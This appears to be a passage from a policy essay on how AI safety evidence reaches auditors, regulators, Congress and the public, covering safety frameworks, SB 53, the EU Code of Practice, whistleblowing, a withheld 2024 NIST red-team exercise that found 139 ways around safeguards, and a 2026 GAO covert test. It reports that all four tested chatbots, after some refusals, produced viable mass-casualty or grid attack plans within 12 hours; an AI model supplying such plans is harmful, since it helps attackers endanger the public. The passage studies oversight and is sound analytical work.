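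The Illinois audit tests whether a company has met its legal duties, which include publishing a safety framework. It doesn't directly test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and it can reveal little if the framework is vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development. An auditor would find it hard to show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way.

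The criteria were demanding, and some companies have since revised their frameworks. But revisions create a problem for auditors. An auditor checking Mythos 5 on its release date would have applied the wording of CB-2 introduced two weeks earlier and had no reason to ask whether the model met the previous wording.

### Reports to regulators

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is also small for these companies. Anthropic, for example, offered its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free usage.

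The California law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Keeping the full text may be the more useful requirement, because an investigator can later compare it with the public version, as METR did with Anthropic's report, even if no official reads it at the time. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

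The European Union relies more on its own regulator. A company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and have qualified outside evaluators test their models. The evaluators must get "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define precisely. In an earlier paper, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, ranging from querying a model to inspecting and modifying its internals. The AI Act also allows much larger fines than California does, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

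Under the code, companies also send the AI Office a report on each model, unredacted unless a national security law requires redactions, so an American company couldn't include a classified US finding. The AI Office could learn more than the public about a company's own biology tests without knowing anything about the NSA's benchmark result.

### Briefings to Congress

Congress can get classified evidence that neither METR nor the AI Office could demand, but its members can seldom say much about it. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in a hearing, so they can speak more freely than their staff. The public may still gain little from what they say. For example, no public document shows whether Senator Warner's remark about Mythos was right.

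Companies and agencies also largely choose when to brief and what to include. De Mooy describes two bills that would reduce this discretion. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Committees would then hear about some bad results even if the company didn't want them to. They still couldn't order a company to withdraw a model, but they could question officials in public, cut budgets and write laws.

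Witnesses can speak more freely when the evidence isn't classified. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack, a month after METR published the results of its investigation at OpenAI. Senators could compare his testimony with the published account, which they can't do with a classified briefing.

### Protection for whistleblowers

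Every other check can fail if a company omits information, and an employee who knows about the omission may be the only person able to report it. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks when they tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act about a grave danger. It doesn't give them a general right to go to the press.

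Evaluators who work inside an AI company aren't its employees, so this protection probably doesn't cover them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights and include exceptions to their confidentiality duties. They also want evaluators protected from retaliation by their own organisation, which might fear losing its access if one of its staff embarrassed the company.

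Employees have fewer ways to raise concerns about classified evidence. A cleared employee can go to an inspector general, and through that office to the congressional intelligence committees, but may commit a crime by telling a reporter. This limits what the public learns. Much of what the public knows about the government's role in choosing GPT-5.6's first customers came from a leaked staff memo. If officials had classified that discussion, the leaker would have risked prison.

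### The NIST exercise of 2024

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with the company Humane Intelligence. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a tool for generating video avatars, with company representatives present. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. They also found some categories in NIST's guide to AI risks too vague to use.

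NIST never published the report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity was the reason, and another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so these explanations rest on unnamed sources.

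The security arguments could have justified withholding the 139 methods, but not the whole report. NIST could have published the number of attempts, the share that succeeded, and how serious the failures were. Without these, the figure of 139 is hard to interpret, because it may include both trivial and alarming failures. The criticism of NIST's guide would have helped anyone trying to apply the guide, without helping attackers. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing.

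The exercise had independent testers and public sponsorship, and the affected companies were present, but nobody outside the Commerce Department had the right to publish the findings. We know the number of methods only because participants and former officials talked to a journalist.

### GAO's covert tests of 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026 and published the results that November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. Investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get help with a mass-casualty attack from two of the chatbots and with an attack on the electrical grid from the other two. Each chatbot refused, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but each also produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans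 through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged that they could work.

GAO named the four chatbots but reported their results under random letters, so readers can't match a company to a result. Readers lose little information this way, because every chatbot failed and the main finding applies to all four. Each faced only one of the two scenarios, so matching names to results wouldn't have shown which was safest. The letters also keep a would-be attacker from learning which chatbot produced which plan.

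GAO's summary of the study shows that the chatbots can provide dangerous information, but it doesn't compare them with an ordinary web search, so readers can't tell how much they add to what an attacker could find anyway. Four tests also can't show how often a less persistent user would succeed. The companies could contest the findings in public because GAO printed their comments in the report.

GAO could do this because it works for Congress and used products that anyone can buy. It didn't need consent from the companies or the White House. The request came from Senator Maggie Hassan, a member of the opposition party. GAO can't test a model before release or with the safeguards removed, and it can't order a company to fix anything. Company officials told GAO that they would keep improving their products' safety. Investigators could check whether they have by repeating the tests on the current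 versions, again without warning the companies.
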